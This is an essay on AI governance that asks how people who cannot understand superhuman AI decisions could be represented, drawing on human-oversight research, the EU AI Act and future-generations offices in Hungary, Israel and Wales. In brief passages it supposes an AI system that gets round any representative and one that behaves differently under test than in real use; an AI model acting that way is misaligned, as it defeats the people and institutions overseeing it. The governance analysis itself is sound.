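# Representing humans who cannot oversee superhuman AI decisions

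## Why people might need someone to speak for them

Legal and political systems have long appointed people to speak for those who cannot speak for themselves. A court names a guardian for an adult with severe dementia. Wales has a commissioner to speak for future generations, and New Zealand law treats the Whanganui River as a legal person and gives it two human guardians. Each arrangement has a represented party, the person, group or thing whose interests are at stake, and a representative, who speaks, sues, votes or bargains for it.

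A newer question is whether arrangements like these could protect ordinary, healthy adults once AI systems make decisions that no human can check. An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than any person or human organisation can. If such a system allocates public money or runs a power grid, the people affected may have no way to assess its reasons. Unlike the river and the dementia patient, they can still speak, vote and go to court, but they would do so without understanding the decision at issue.

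People would need a representative much less if they could oversee the AI themselves, so it helps to specify what oversight requires.

### Understanding and power

Meaningful oversight requires understanding a decision well enough to judge it and having the power to change or stop it. For example, an engineer who sees a fault can't correct it without access to the controls, and a stop button doesn't help an official who can't tell when to press it.

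Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive a slightly longer list of conditions from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), they know that the risk is imminent and which action to take (epistemic access), they can carry the action out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). Each condition can fail separately. A stop button may be broken. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that nobody could stay focused on it. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software has the necessary power and knowledge, but will use them to make its decisions worse.

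Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar allowance. A reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome, but automated checks and limits on what a system may do without permission can spare the reviewer from checking most individual decisions. People may therefore be able to oversee an AI system without reading everything it produces, if what they do see is enough to judge by.

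By the autumn of 2026, it was already doubtful that people could oversee some of the work AI systems were doing. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down and had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof. Agents are AI systems that carry out long series of steps on their own. They finished about 88 hours after the first ones started, having sent 2.7 million messages, or some 500 a minute. They also produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Someone reading full-time at an ordinary pace would need more than 3,000 years to get through that much text.

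OpenAI's staff steered the overall effort. They chose the problems, gave groups of agents different versions to attack, moved agents to this problem from others when it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI also says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout. At that volume, though, the staff could have read only a small fraction of what happened during the run, so software must have done most of the monitoring.

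Mathematicians can use AI agents' work without having to trust the agents, because a computer can check a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result had passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Few decisions about people's lives can be checked this way, and even a verified answer can come without a usable explanation. In September 2026, Scientific American described how the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used language models on a related problem about fluids. Lean confirmed the proof, but Buckmaster found the models' explanation in English "barely readable", and the two began working through the steps one by one so that other researchers could follow them.

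Human oversight can also fail in everyday use of AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who must approve one action after another gradually stop looking at what they approve, a habit known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's stated plan to predict what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. The paper adds that supervising erodes the skills it depends on, an effect the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in automated industrial plants in 1983. As the machine does more, the operator gets less practice and is least ready when the machine fails.

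Part of the evidence on AI agents in their position paper comes from self-reports and early studies. They also think better design would help, for instance interfaces that make users pause at important moments, rotation of tired staff, and exercises that maintain skills. That seems right for a reviewer who is bored or overloaded, but better design would do much less for one who is alert and well trained yet unable to follow the decision.

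The power to intervene is also limited. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work well on agents, and that some actions may be impossible to undo. Close oversight also costs money and reduces the independence that makes an agent useful, so whoever deploys one has an ongoing incentive to limit oversight.

### What European law requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law, though the duty does not yet apply. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

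- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

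The first three items on the list concern understanding and the last two concern power, so the article requires both parts of meaningful oversight. It has no provision for a high-risk system whose output no human could interpret. On a strict reading, such a system would be unlawful because nobody could effectively oversee it. On a looser reading, a trained official with a working stop button might be enough, because overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Nobody will have to choose between these readings for some time.

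The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) records that the rules for most of these high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public services such as health care. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were running late. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

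### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes opaque AI reasoning from incomprehensible AI reasoning. Reasoning is opaque when people cannot see it but could follow it if someone showed it to them. It is incomprehensible when people could not follow it even if they saw all of it, so disclosure would not help them understand it.

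COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a clear example of opacity. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it, with written warnings, although its developer kept the method a trade secret. The program is a fairly simple statistical model, and an ordinary statistician could have explained it to the court if the developer had published it. Another of Rost's examples is a 200-page legal judgment. It may be too hard for most readers, but a diligent one can understand it because the judge and the reader have the same sort of mind.

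Disclosure, along with research on reading the internal workings of neural networks, is therefore the remedy for opacity, but disclosure does nothing about incomprehensibility. Even for opacity, it is imperfect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who supervise software agents, cites earlier findings that information from AI systems is hard for some users to understand and misleads others.

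Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal condition of a system far more capable than any human. If the system's advantage comes from mental operations that people cannot perform, forcing it to reason in human terms would remove that advantage. This argument is about systems that do not yet exist, and Rost accepts that the conclusion would change considerably if the obstacle turned out to be only opacity. In an intermediate case, a person could follow every step of a chain of reasoning, but the whole chain might be too long to follow in a lifetime. The Navier–Stokes agents' 130 billion tokens were perhaps mostly like that. Length is the more hopeful problem because many people can divide a long text between them or check samples of it, whereas they cannot divide up an idea that no human can grasp.

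The capability gap is the difference in ability between the party that makes decisions and the party meant to check them. The gap between central banks and legislators is moderate, or "bounded" in Rost's terms. Most legislators could not set interest rates, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint someone else. The gap becomes extreme, or "radical", when the checking party can no longer evaluate the decisions for itself. Overseers might be able to evaluate an AI system's decisions about road maintenance but not the same system's decisions about epidemic planning, and better tools could let them evaluate more. The boundary between the two kinds of gap is therefore not a fixed level of machine intelligence.

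### What a representative does

Much of the modern vocabulary of representation comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). One older tradition defined representatives by authorisation, meaning that others have given them the right to act and are therefore bound by what they do. Another defined them by accountability, meaning that they must answer afterwards to the people they acted for. Authorisation concerns how the relationship begins and accountability how it ends, so Pitkin thought neither explained what a representative should do in between. Pitkin's own account adds the idea of acting for others, which means acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them.

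Pitkin held that people who have a representative must be capable of action and judgement themselves; otherwise someone is merely taking care of them. Healthy adults meet this condition much more easily than rivers do. Pitkin also held that a representative may sometimes go against people's wishes but then owes them a good explanation in terms of their own interest. If a superhuman AI's decision is incomprehensible, there may be nobody who can give that explanation.

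The old dispute over how far a representative should follow people's wishes has two standard positions. A delegate does what people say they want, while a trustee does what it judges best for them, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would do as their member of parliament. An extreme capability gap between people and AI creates problems for both roles. People can tell a delegate what they care about, such as short waiting times or a hospital within half an hour's drive, but they cannot instruct it on a choice they do not understand. They can leave that choice to a trustee, but they then have little basis for judging whether it chose well.

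### Absence, incapacity and incomprehension

People and things need representatives for different reasons, and the reason affects what can go wrong.

People who are not yet born need someone to speak for them because they cannot appoint a representative, give instructions or complain. Whoever speaks for them has to guess what they will want, and may make the guess that suits their own interests. But living people can study and argue over the decisions involved, such as those about public debt or nuclear waste, so they can at least tell when someone who says they speak for future people is making baseless claims.

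When an adult has severe dementia, her friends remember what she valued, she may have written it down, and she may still show pleasure or distress. She can no longer weigh a decision such as whether to have an operation, but her doctor, her daughter and a judge can, and any of them can notice if her guardian is choosing badly.

A healthy adult facing a superhuman AI decision cannot understand it, but she knows what she wants and can say so. She can also choose and dismiss a representative, and describe what has happened to her. This puts her in a far better position than the unborn or a dementia patient, whose representatives help by doing what they cannot. But no human representative can do the same for her, because judges, expert witnesses and representatives don't understand the decision either.

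That leaves roughly two kinds of representative, a human or another AI system. A human representative can work without understanding the decision, by watching results, insisting on procedures and bargaining for limits on what the AI may do. An AI representative, meaning one that speaks, votes or bargains for a particular person or group, might understand the decision, but the person it speaks for would then have a second system that she cannot check.

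Someone who cannot understand a superhuman decision should also not be treated as incapacitated. Guardianship often takes legal powers away from the person it protects, on the ground that she can no longer use them. But this person is still entirely competent to run her own life, and she needs her vote and her right to sue more than before.

### The health-budget case

Suppose that a region hands its health budget to an AI system, and average health improves. The system makes 5,000 decisions a day about night shifts, scanners, drug purchases and operating lists, and each depends on the others and on forecasts that no person can evaluate. A region could reach this point gradually. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) describes a slide in which people first let a more capable system carry out their policies, then let it pick the tasks, and finally let it set the priorities. The health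 authority employs twenty reviewers, who each have just under two minutes per decision in an eight-hour day, and reviewing linked decisions one at a time would miss most of what matters. Now suppose a town loses the night shift in its maternity ward. A pregnant woman there can complain, vote against the regional government and take the authority to court. But neither she nor her lawyer nor the judge can find out whether the closure was an error, a fair sacrifice that saved more lives elsewhere, or a wrong done to her town because its residents were easy to neglect. The authority can stop the system, but that would halt health spending for the whole region, and nobody on the staff has planned a budget by hand for years.

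Any arrangement for representing her assumes that the AI system responds to law and institutions. The authority has to obey the court, and the system has to do what the authority tells it. If either fails to do so, a representative can win every argument and change nothing. Rost explicitly makes the same assumption, supposing a system that is "minimally aligned" in the sense that it at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and regards questions of governance as moot otherwise. This is a large assumption, but even if it holds, a representative still has plenty to do, because a perfectly obedient system serves whoever writes its instructions, and a finance ministry and a pregnant woman may want quite different things from it.

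There are several views about what would help her:

- An independent public office could examine the system's decisions on everyone's behalf and publish its objections, much as commissioners for future generations do.
- Parliaments could give her representative a seat, or the power to delay or veto, so that an objection is costly to ignore.
- The law could place whoever runs the system under a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for her, without conflicts of interest.
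- Courts could grant a guardian standing, the right to bring a case, on behalf of the town or its patients, as some legal systems have done for rivers.
- She could have an AI representative of her own, able to follow the budget and bargain over it.
- Lazar and Pascal would refuse the handover in the first place, since they hold that institutions run by people must keep meaningful control and that setting some AI systems to control others is not an adequate substitute.
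- A last view puts all the effort into the budget system itself, on the ground that a system which reliably cares about her interests leaves a representative little to add, and one which does not will probably get round any representative she has.

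## Public offices that speak for future generations

An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints against public authorities and reports on what went wrong. Hungary, Israel and Wales have each set up a related office to represent people not yet born. Their records are useful evidence on whether an independent office could help the woman in the health-budget case, although none was designed for decisions its own staff could not understand.

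### The case for an independent office

Suppose the woman wants to challenge the closure of her maternity ward in court. She has to find out what the health authority did wrong, when the authority holds nearly all the documents, and she has to pay for experts. If she wins, most of the benefit goes to her neighbours, who paid nothing. Few people would do this. A permanent office with its own scientists and lawyers, and a legal right to see the documents, takes on the effort and expense for individuals and gets better at the work with each case.

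Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, argues that either of two conditions justifies a specialised ombudsman. One is that nobody can say exactly whose rights a decision violates. The other is that the violators know so much more than the victims that a state-funded lawyer would not close the gap. Tóth Ambrusné, a legal adviser in the Hungarian office, thought its work met both. An AI system that moves money among thousands of health services would also meet both, since nobody could list the patients who lost out and the system would know far more than they did.

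An ombudsman can also step in earlier than a court, which usually hears a case after the decision, when the forest may already be gone. If ministries have to consult the office on draft laws, it can object while a plan is still easy to change. A long fixed term gives the ombudsman less reason to think about the next election. The office mostly investigates and advises, so elected politicians still make the decisions and answer for them. This makes the office easier to defend than an unelected body with a veto. It may still have influence. Tóth Ambrusné reports that announcing an investigation was sometimes enough to make an authority take the environment into account.

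### Hungary's green ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created the post of Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in December 2007, almost unanimously, after years of lobbying by the civic group Protect the Future. One party had objected to paying for another state body, so the bill also abolished a deputy ombudsman's post. In May 2008, after three failed rounds of voting, parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp to the post. His staff of 35 included 19 lawyers, two biologists, two economists, an engineer and a doctor.

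The law gave the commissioner considerable protection. The term was six years, two more than parliament's. Parliament could remove him only for exceptional reasons and by a two-thirds majority. Parliament also set the budget, about 260 million forints a year.

Anyone could complain to the office, and Fülöp could open a case without a complaint. A team of lawyers, joined by a scientist from the relevant field, could enter any premises and read any document without a court's permission. The team sent its draft findings to everyone involved for comment. The final statement usually contained recommendations, which the recipient had to answer by a deadline but did not have to follow.

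Fülöp could also seek the suspension of an official decision if it looked illegal and might cause irreversible damage to the environment. He could tell a company or private person to stop a harmful activity and, if the reply was unsatisfactory, ask a court to suspend it. He could appeal against environmental decisions, join other people's lawsuits and take laws to the Constitutional Court. Tóth Ambrusné notes that none of Hungary's other three ombudsmen had powers this strong.

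In its first year and a half, to the end of 2009, the office received 422 complaints. It opened 271 investigations and completed 97 of them. Of those, 37 ended in a formal statement, and 26 found that someone had acted improperly. The other 174 investigations were still open, a backlog that Tóth Ambrusné attributes to training staff and working out procedures at the same time.

Most of the successes Tóth Ambrusné describes were local. A Budapest district wanted to allow denser building beside a busy motorway, where noise and air pollution already exceeded the legal limits. After Fülöp objected, the district dropped the plan and ordered an impact assessment. Miskolc rewrote its draft emergency smog plan, which had not defined a "smog situation". In Mohács, inspectors failed to act against a noisy fibreboard factory until the office took up a complaint from two neighbours.

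He did worse when more money was at stake. Developers and councils with a large investment to protect usually disputed his right to investigate. The authorities rejected his objections to a power plant beside the World Heritage wine region around Szerencs, and a court sided with them. The council in Páty refused to give up a golf course with a hotel and at least 1,400 homes. He criticised the 2010 state budget in a formal statement, wrote to the prime minister and held a conference, but none of this affected the budget.

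Ministries could also easily leave him out. They had to consult him on draft laws that affected the environment, but sometimes sent the drafts too late for a useful reply. The law entitled him to help shape Hungary's positions in European Union negotiations, but the government never gave him the documents. This insider's account doesn't include how many of the 26 findings led anyone to change course. But it describes the failures openly, and their pattern is believable.

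In many of these cases the office represented living people, such as the factory's neighbours in Mohács, who could hear the noise. The law that set up the office chiefly protected the existing right to a healthy environment, and Fülöp interpreted it to include the interests of future people. Despite the commissioner's title, Hungary's record is therefore better evidence about helping living people who face a far better-informed authority than about speaking for the unborn.

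The office lost its independence less than four years after it opened. In the 2010 election, the opposition alliance of Fidesz and the Christian Democrats won more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution, which it did the following year. A law in force from 1 January 2012 replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights (Krajnyák, 2023, *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*). The commissioner for future generations became one of that commissioner's two deputies.

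Fülöp had argued that environmental cases need many kinds of expertise and would suffer inside a hierarchy. He asked the Constitutional Court to review the change, but the court rejected the case because his legal successor, the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, didn't want to continue it. Fülöp resigned in 2012, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a history by the merged office (AJBH). The two-thirds rule had protected him from dismissal, but a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution could still change the post.

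The deputy can no longer order polluters to stop or take them to court, and now has to persuade the Commissioner to open an investigation or challenge a law. Krajnyák adds, in the merger's favour, that Fülöp had seldom used the powers against polluters, partly because they overlapped with the work of environmental authorities, and that supporters of a single office feared separate ombudsmen would interpret the law in conflicting ways. The deputies' staff and publicity have also grown in recent years.

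The deputy still has some influence as a respected adviser to the courts. In 2017 the Constitutional Court relied on a brief from the Commissioner and the deputy when it ruled against selling protected nature areas without a legal guarantee of their upkeep. A year later it used the deputy's arguments when it struck down a rule that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells. Parliament still elects the deputy by a two-thirds vote, but since the merger the deputy has depended on the Commissioner to start most actions.

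### Israel's right to take time

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its commissioner could demand information from state agencies and comment on any bill or regulation that might harm future people, either in committee or in an opinion attached to the bill. The law gave him no power to block anything.

It did give him the right to enough time to prepare an opinion. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) calls this perhaps his most significant power. If the commissioner said he needed to collect data on a bill, the committee's chair might have to postpone the discussion. Krajnyák explains how this became an informal veto. The Knesset had to make some decisions by a legal deadline, and the commissioner claimed the right to give an informed opinion on those too. Members in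 a hurry therefore had a reason to bargain with him before he asked for a delay.

The first commissioner, quoted by the Foundation, wrote that he rarely used the power and did so behind the scenes, because an open delay would antagonise everyone. Krajnyák describes him as more willing to exploit his bargaining position. Both accounts may be right, since a threat can work without being carried out. Such a threat leaves little trace in the parliamentary record, so it is hard to say how many bills he changed.

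The commissioner's term ended in 2006, and Krajnyák dates the commission's abolition to 2007. Members of the Knesset had complained about its cost and felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One objected that it had confused supplying facts and a range of positions with "determining morally what is good and what is bad", which was the job of elected members.

This objection has some force. Future people can't say how much growth they would give up for cleaner water, so whoever speaks for them has to supply a view of what matters. The problem is smaller for healthy adults, who can tell a representative what they value. But if an office's staff can't assess the facts of a decision, they may have little to contribute except values, and elected politicians will feel they can supply those themselves.

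### Wales and the power to recommend

Wales gave its commissioner much less power. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets national well-being goals and requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to set objectives and take the long term into account. The Future Generations Commissioner's job is to encourage public bodies to work this way. The deputy commissioner, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, has compared the role to a coach's. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by contrast, can set legal standards and check that public bodies meet them.

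The commissioner's strongest tool is a review under section 20 of the Act. Public bodies must take part, provide evidence and respond to the recommendations, but they don't have to carry them out. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, held two reviews. Her successor, Derek Walker, announced his first, a review of energy policy called Project Ynni, in July 2026. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported that he would spend the summer gathering views and announce the review's exact focus in October.

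*Fit for the Future?*, a March 2026 report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, assessed the Act's first ten years. Witnesses repeatedly told the committee that the Act lacked enforcement power. Several environmental groups said that nobody had used it successfully to challenge a public body's decision, and attempts to stop new fast-food outlets had failed. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, thought that courts could enforce some of the duties, but these are procedural. A judge could ask whether a council had considered the long term, but not whether its decision was good.

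Public bodies were generally doing the planning and reporting that the Act requires. Several witnesses doubted this work made much difference, and the Welsh Local Government Association said people often ignored the reports. In the committee's public engagement work, people said the Act had done little about problems they could see around them, such as polluted rivers and declining town centres.

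In *A year of impact powering change*, Walker credits his office's advocacy and support with helping to expand a scheme that puts Welsh vegetables in school meals from six local authorities to 18. Howe told the committee that the threat of a section 20 review had sometimes been enough to prompt action. These are the commissioners' own accounts. Walker also said he was "frustrated at progress" in BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

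Funding is another weakness. Section 20 reviews are expensive, and the Welsh Government funds the commissioner, whose job includes criticising it. The office used to save money in quieter years to pay for reviews, but a change in accounting rules now prevents it from holding reserves. The committee called this unacceptable and wanted an immediate solution. In the longer term, it recommended that the Welsh Government consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner.

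The committee also recommended stronger accountability, including that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges when a public body's decision goes against the Act's principles and goals. Views on enforcement were fairly evenly split. Public health bodies and others feared that stronger enforcement would lead public bodies to concentrate on compliance and stop cooperating. Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, said the government had deliberately chosen not to give people legally enforceable rights under the Act, and saw no need to change the rules on enforcement.

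The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop warned the committee that Israel's commissioner had lost the post after one term because it was too powerful. The Israeli and Hungarian cases aren't enough to conclude that offices like these can't be both strong and lasting. Hungary reorganised its ombudsmen in general, and New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, whose main role is to investigate, dates from 1986. I expect politicians to tolerate an office that asks awkward questions for longer than one that can delay their bills, but there are too few cases to be sure.

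### The call to pause data centres

Walker's most direct intervention on AI concerns data centres. On 21 November 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026) reported that Walker wanted Wales to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards, and wanted decisions to be in line with the 2015 Act. In December, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (Shipton, 2026) reported that the charity CPRW supported a pause until the centres' collective environmental impact could be fully assessed.

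Councils normally consider planning applications one by one, so the combined effect of many data centres is easy to miss. According to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026), Wales had 154 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2024, the most in Great Britain outside London, and it has two of the UK Government's AI Growth Zones. An office with a national remit is well placed to see the combined effect.

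The known positions of the Welsh and UK governments predate Walker's call. In September, Welsh ministers stopped Cardiff council from approving a data centre on a hospital park-and-ride site (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). In November, they took over the decision on a huge data centre in the east of the city, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, had also ruled out a moratorium. *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres* (James, 2026) reports that he acknowledged people's concerns but described the centres as a potential "magnet" for investment.

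Welsh ministers can take a planning decision away from a council, but the commissioner can only ask them to. His request also depends on quantities people can measure, such as water use and demand on the grid, so it doesn't show how his office would cope with a decision made by the AI inside the building.

### The UN, the EU and an ombudsman for AI

International offices for future generations have been slow to appear. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General proposed a High Commissioner for Future Generations and a special envoy, among other ideas. Krajnyák found that ten years later governments had adopted none of them. The UN has since created the post of Special Envoy for Future Generations, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026). An envoy can raise an issue with governments but has no power comparable to Fülöp's right to enter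 a factory.

The European Commission has had a member responsible for intergenerational fairness since December 2024. This commissioner also covers youth, culture and sport. The Commission is the executive that proposes European laws, so the role is closer to a minister's than to an ombudsman's.

An ombudsman for people affected by AI would fill a gap described by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee warns that people often don't know that an AI system has affected them, that the systems are opaque, and that gaps between regulators will leave some victims without redress. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. A regulator mainly sets and enforces rules for companies and public bodies, while an ombudsman investigates individual complaints, so the new regulator could do both jobs only if it had a duty to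 investigate them.

Such an office would also need enough staff. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported in February 2026 that regulators thought legal powers alone would not be enough. It also reported that at least 13 British regulators already had some responsibility for AI, though none dealt with it exclusively.

The EU has instead given existing bodies new tools. Under the EU AI Act, people can complain to the national authorities that supervise AI products, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. Some ombudsmen therefore have a right to see documents that is close to Hungary's. Access to documents counters secrecy, but it doesn't help when nobody could follow an AI's reasoning.

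### An ombudsman for the health budget

Suppose the region appoints a health-budget commissioner with all of Fülöp's original powers, and the woman complains about the maternity ward. Investigators go to the health authority and collect the system's instructions, data, forecasts and a complete record of how it reached the decision, but they still can't say whether closing the ward was right.

Fülöp's investigators had an easier task than the health-budget commissioner would. In each of his local successes, they could explain a specific fault to a council, such as noise above a legal limit or a missing definition. When he lost, he usually understood the problem well enough but couldn't make anyone act. The commissioner would also have trouble getting people to act, and often wouldn't know what to ask for.

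The commissioner would also have too many decisions to investigate individually. Fülöp's office completed 97 investigations in about 18 months, and the budget system would make about 2.7 million decisions in that time. The commissioner would do better to look for faults that affect many decisions at once, and could find some of these faults without following the system's reasoning.

The instructions are the best place to start, because people wrote them. If the authority told the system to produce as many years of healthy life as possible for the money, but said nothing about how far a woman in labour should have to travel, any resident can understand the omission and argue about it. Even if the investigators could not show that the omission caused this closure, they could recommend a limit on travel time, and the authority could add one without understanding the rest of the budget.

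They could also check the facts the system relied on. For example, it might have used population figures from before a large housing estate opened, and so expected too few births. An error like that undermines the decision however good the later reasoning was. Checking data is slow, dull work, but ombudsmen's offices already do work of this kind.

Results are harder to interpret. The office could count births on the way to hospital and compare the town with others, or check whether poorer towns had lost more services than richer ones. A clear pattern would justify asking the authority for a public explanation, but it wouldn't prove neglect, because small wards in remote places may cost more per birth. Some results would also arrive too late. A town could learn within a year that ambulances were taking too long, but the effects of cutting a programme to prevent heart disease might take decades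 to show.

Investigators could also run the system again with the town's average income raised and everything else unchanged. If the ward stayed open, they would have strong evidence that income had affected the decision, even if they couldn't say how. This would require the legal right to operate a copy of the system, which goes beyond Hungary's right to enter premises and read documents. They would also need some assurance that the system behaved the same way in a test as in real use.

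Finally, the office could examine how the authority's own staff behaved, including whether they consulted the town, whether the twenty reviewers had time to do anything useful, and whether anyone could run the health service if the system stopped. Courts could enforce duties like these, much as Smyth suggests for the Welsh Act. But Welsh public bodies have mostly met their planning and reporting duties while making uneven progress in practice, and a health authority could likewise follow every procedure and still close the wrong ward.

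An office that did all this would be worth having because it would probably catch bad data, careless instructions and some kinds of discrimination, and the woman could take her complaint there without paying for a lawyer. The regional government shouldn't control the office's funding, because that government may be saving money through the AI system. Even with such an office, she still wouldn't know whether a closure based on sound data and sensible instructions was fair to her town.

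The power to seek a suspension would help least. Fülöp's test required a decision to look illegal on its face and to threaten irreversible damage, and a decision that nobody understands may not look illegal. The region could drop the first condition and let the commissioner seek to suspend any closure that might lead to deaths. But the system's decisions depend on one another. Keeping the ward open for three months might take midwives from a hospital across the region, where other women would be at greater risk. The commissioner represents those women too, and would have no way to know which group needed the midwives more.

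## Seats, delays and vetoes for people who cannot vote

Hungary's commissioner for future generations could investigate almost anyone, but he couldn't change the state budget. The philosopher Rupert Read argues in *Guardians of the Future* (2012) that the office was in the wrong place, because most of its powers concerned officials and polluters and it could do little about a new law that harmed future people. Read quotes the commissioner's right-hand man, János Zlinszky, describing the office as a watchdog rather than a guard dog. It could warn people, but it relied on those with power to act.

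Read and several other theorists conclude that absent people need representatives in lawmaking who can vote on bills or delay them. Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a philosopher at the University of Stavanger, gives the main reason in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (2016). Politicians who want to keep their seats have to please voters, and people who are not yet born cannot reward or punish them. An adviser does not change that incentive, but a government has more reason to listen to someone whose vote it needs or who can delay its bill by a year.

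### Seats for a proxy electorate

In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Since the unborn can't vote, he wanted the "environmental sustainability lobby", meaning environmental groups and their members, to elect these representatives from its own ranks. They would propose bills and vote on them like any other member of parliament, and the lobby could vote them out at the next election if they neglected future generations. The scheme assumes that environmentalists care about future people and know what threatens them.

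Dobson didn't say how many seats to reserve. Ekeli assumes 5 or 10 per cent, which would be 10 or 20 members in a parliament of 200. These members would lose whenever the other parties united against them. But they could put subjects on the agenda that nobody else would raise, and in a closely divided parliament they could trade their votes on minor matters for support on the ones they cared about.

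One obvious objection is that environmentalists would have two votes each and everyone else one. Dobson replied that they could give up their ordinary vote, and might not mind much, since a vote for the future is largely a vote for policies they already want. Ekeli accepts that this might work, but thinks the choice of electorate is a deeper problem. Many other people care about future generations, and public debt and pensions affect those generations, as pollution does. People also disagree in good faith about what would help. More nuclear power would cut carbon emissions, for instance, but some people think it would expose future generations to grave risks. Dobson's scheme lets one movement answer such questions on behalf of future generations before parliament has debated them.

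Ekeli once suggested giving every voter a second vote, for special seats contested by parties founded to protect future people. That would be fairer, but it would leave the choice to the same voters whose short-sightedness was the original problem.

### A minority's right to delay

Ekeli's later proposal, in *Constitutional Experiments* (2009), needs no special seats. If at least a third of ordinary legislators believed that a bill could seriously harm future generations, they could postpone its final passage until after the next election. They could instead demand a referendum, to be held one to two years later.

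Legislators who wanted the delay would first have to present a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would justify concern if nobody rebutted it. The burden of proof would then pass to those who denied the danger. A smaller group of legislators who opposed the delay, perhaps a tenth, could challenge it in a constitutional court. The court could cancel the delay if it found the evidence unconvincing or suspected a political tactic. Otherwise voters would hear the argument during the election campaign, and the new parliament would decide by simple majority. The bill could still pass if the same majority was re-elected and had not changed its mind.

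The rule could work as a threat, like the Israeli commissioner's right to ask for time. Ekeli expects ministers to write bills that a worried third of parliament could accept, so that nobody needs to use the rule. It would be useless against a short-sighted bloc with more than two-thirds of the seats. A majority that large merged the Hungarian commissioner's office into another body.

Finland had a similar rule, though it was not specifically about future generations. Until 1992, one-third of its members of parliament (67) could postpone an ordinary bill for later reconsideration, and until 1987 the bill could be reconsidered only after an election (Mattila 1997, *From qualified majority to simple majority*). Mattila compared the parties' voting power before and after the change with the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a party's votes would turn a losing side into a winning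 one. Large parties gained power relative to small ones after the rule was abolished. A right to delay therefore strengthens small parties, whatever they want to use it for, and Ekeli relies on the prima facie case and the court to ensure that they use it to protect future generations.

The German political scientist Tine Stein would give the power to delay bills to a separate ecological council. Parliament would elect its members to a single nine-year term, so that they needn't worry about popularity. Ekeli doubts that they would stay independent, because the longer the council could delay a bill, the more the parties would want their own people on it.

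### Guardians chosen by lot

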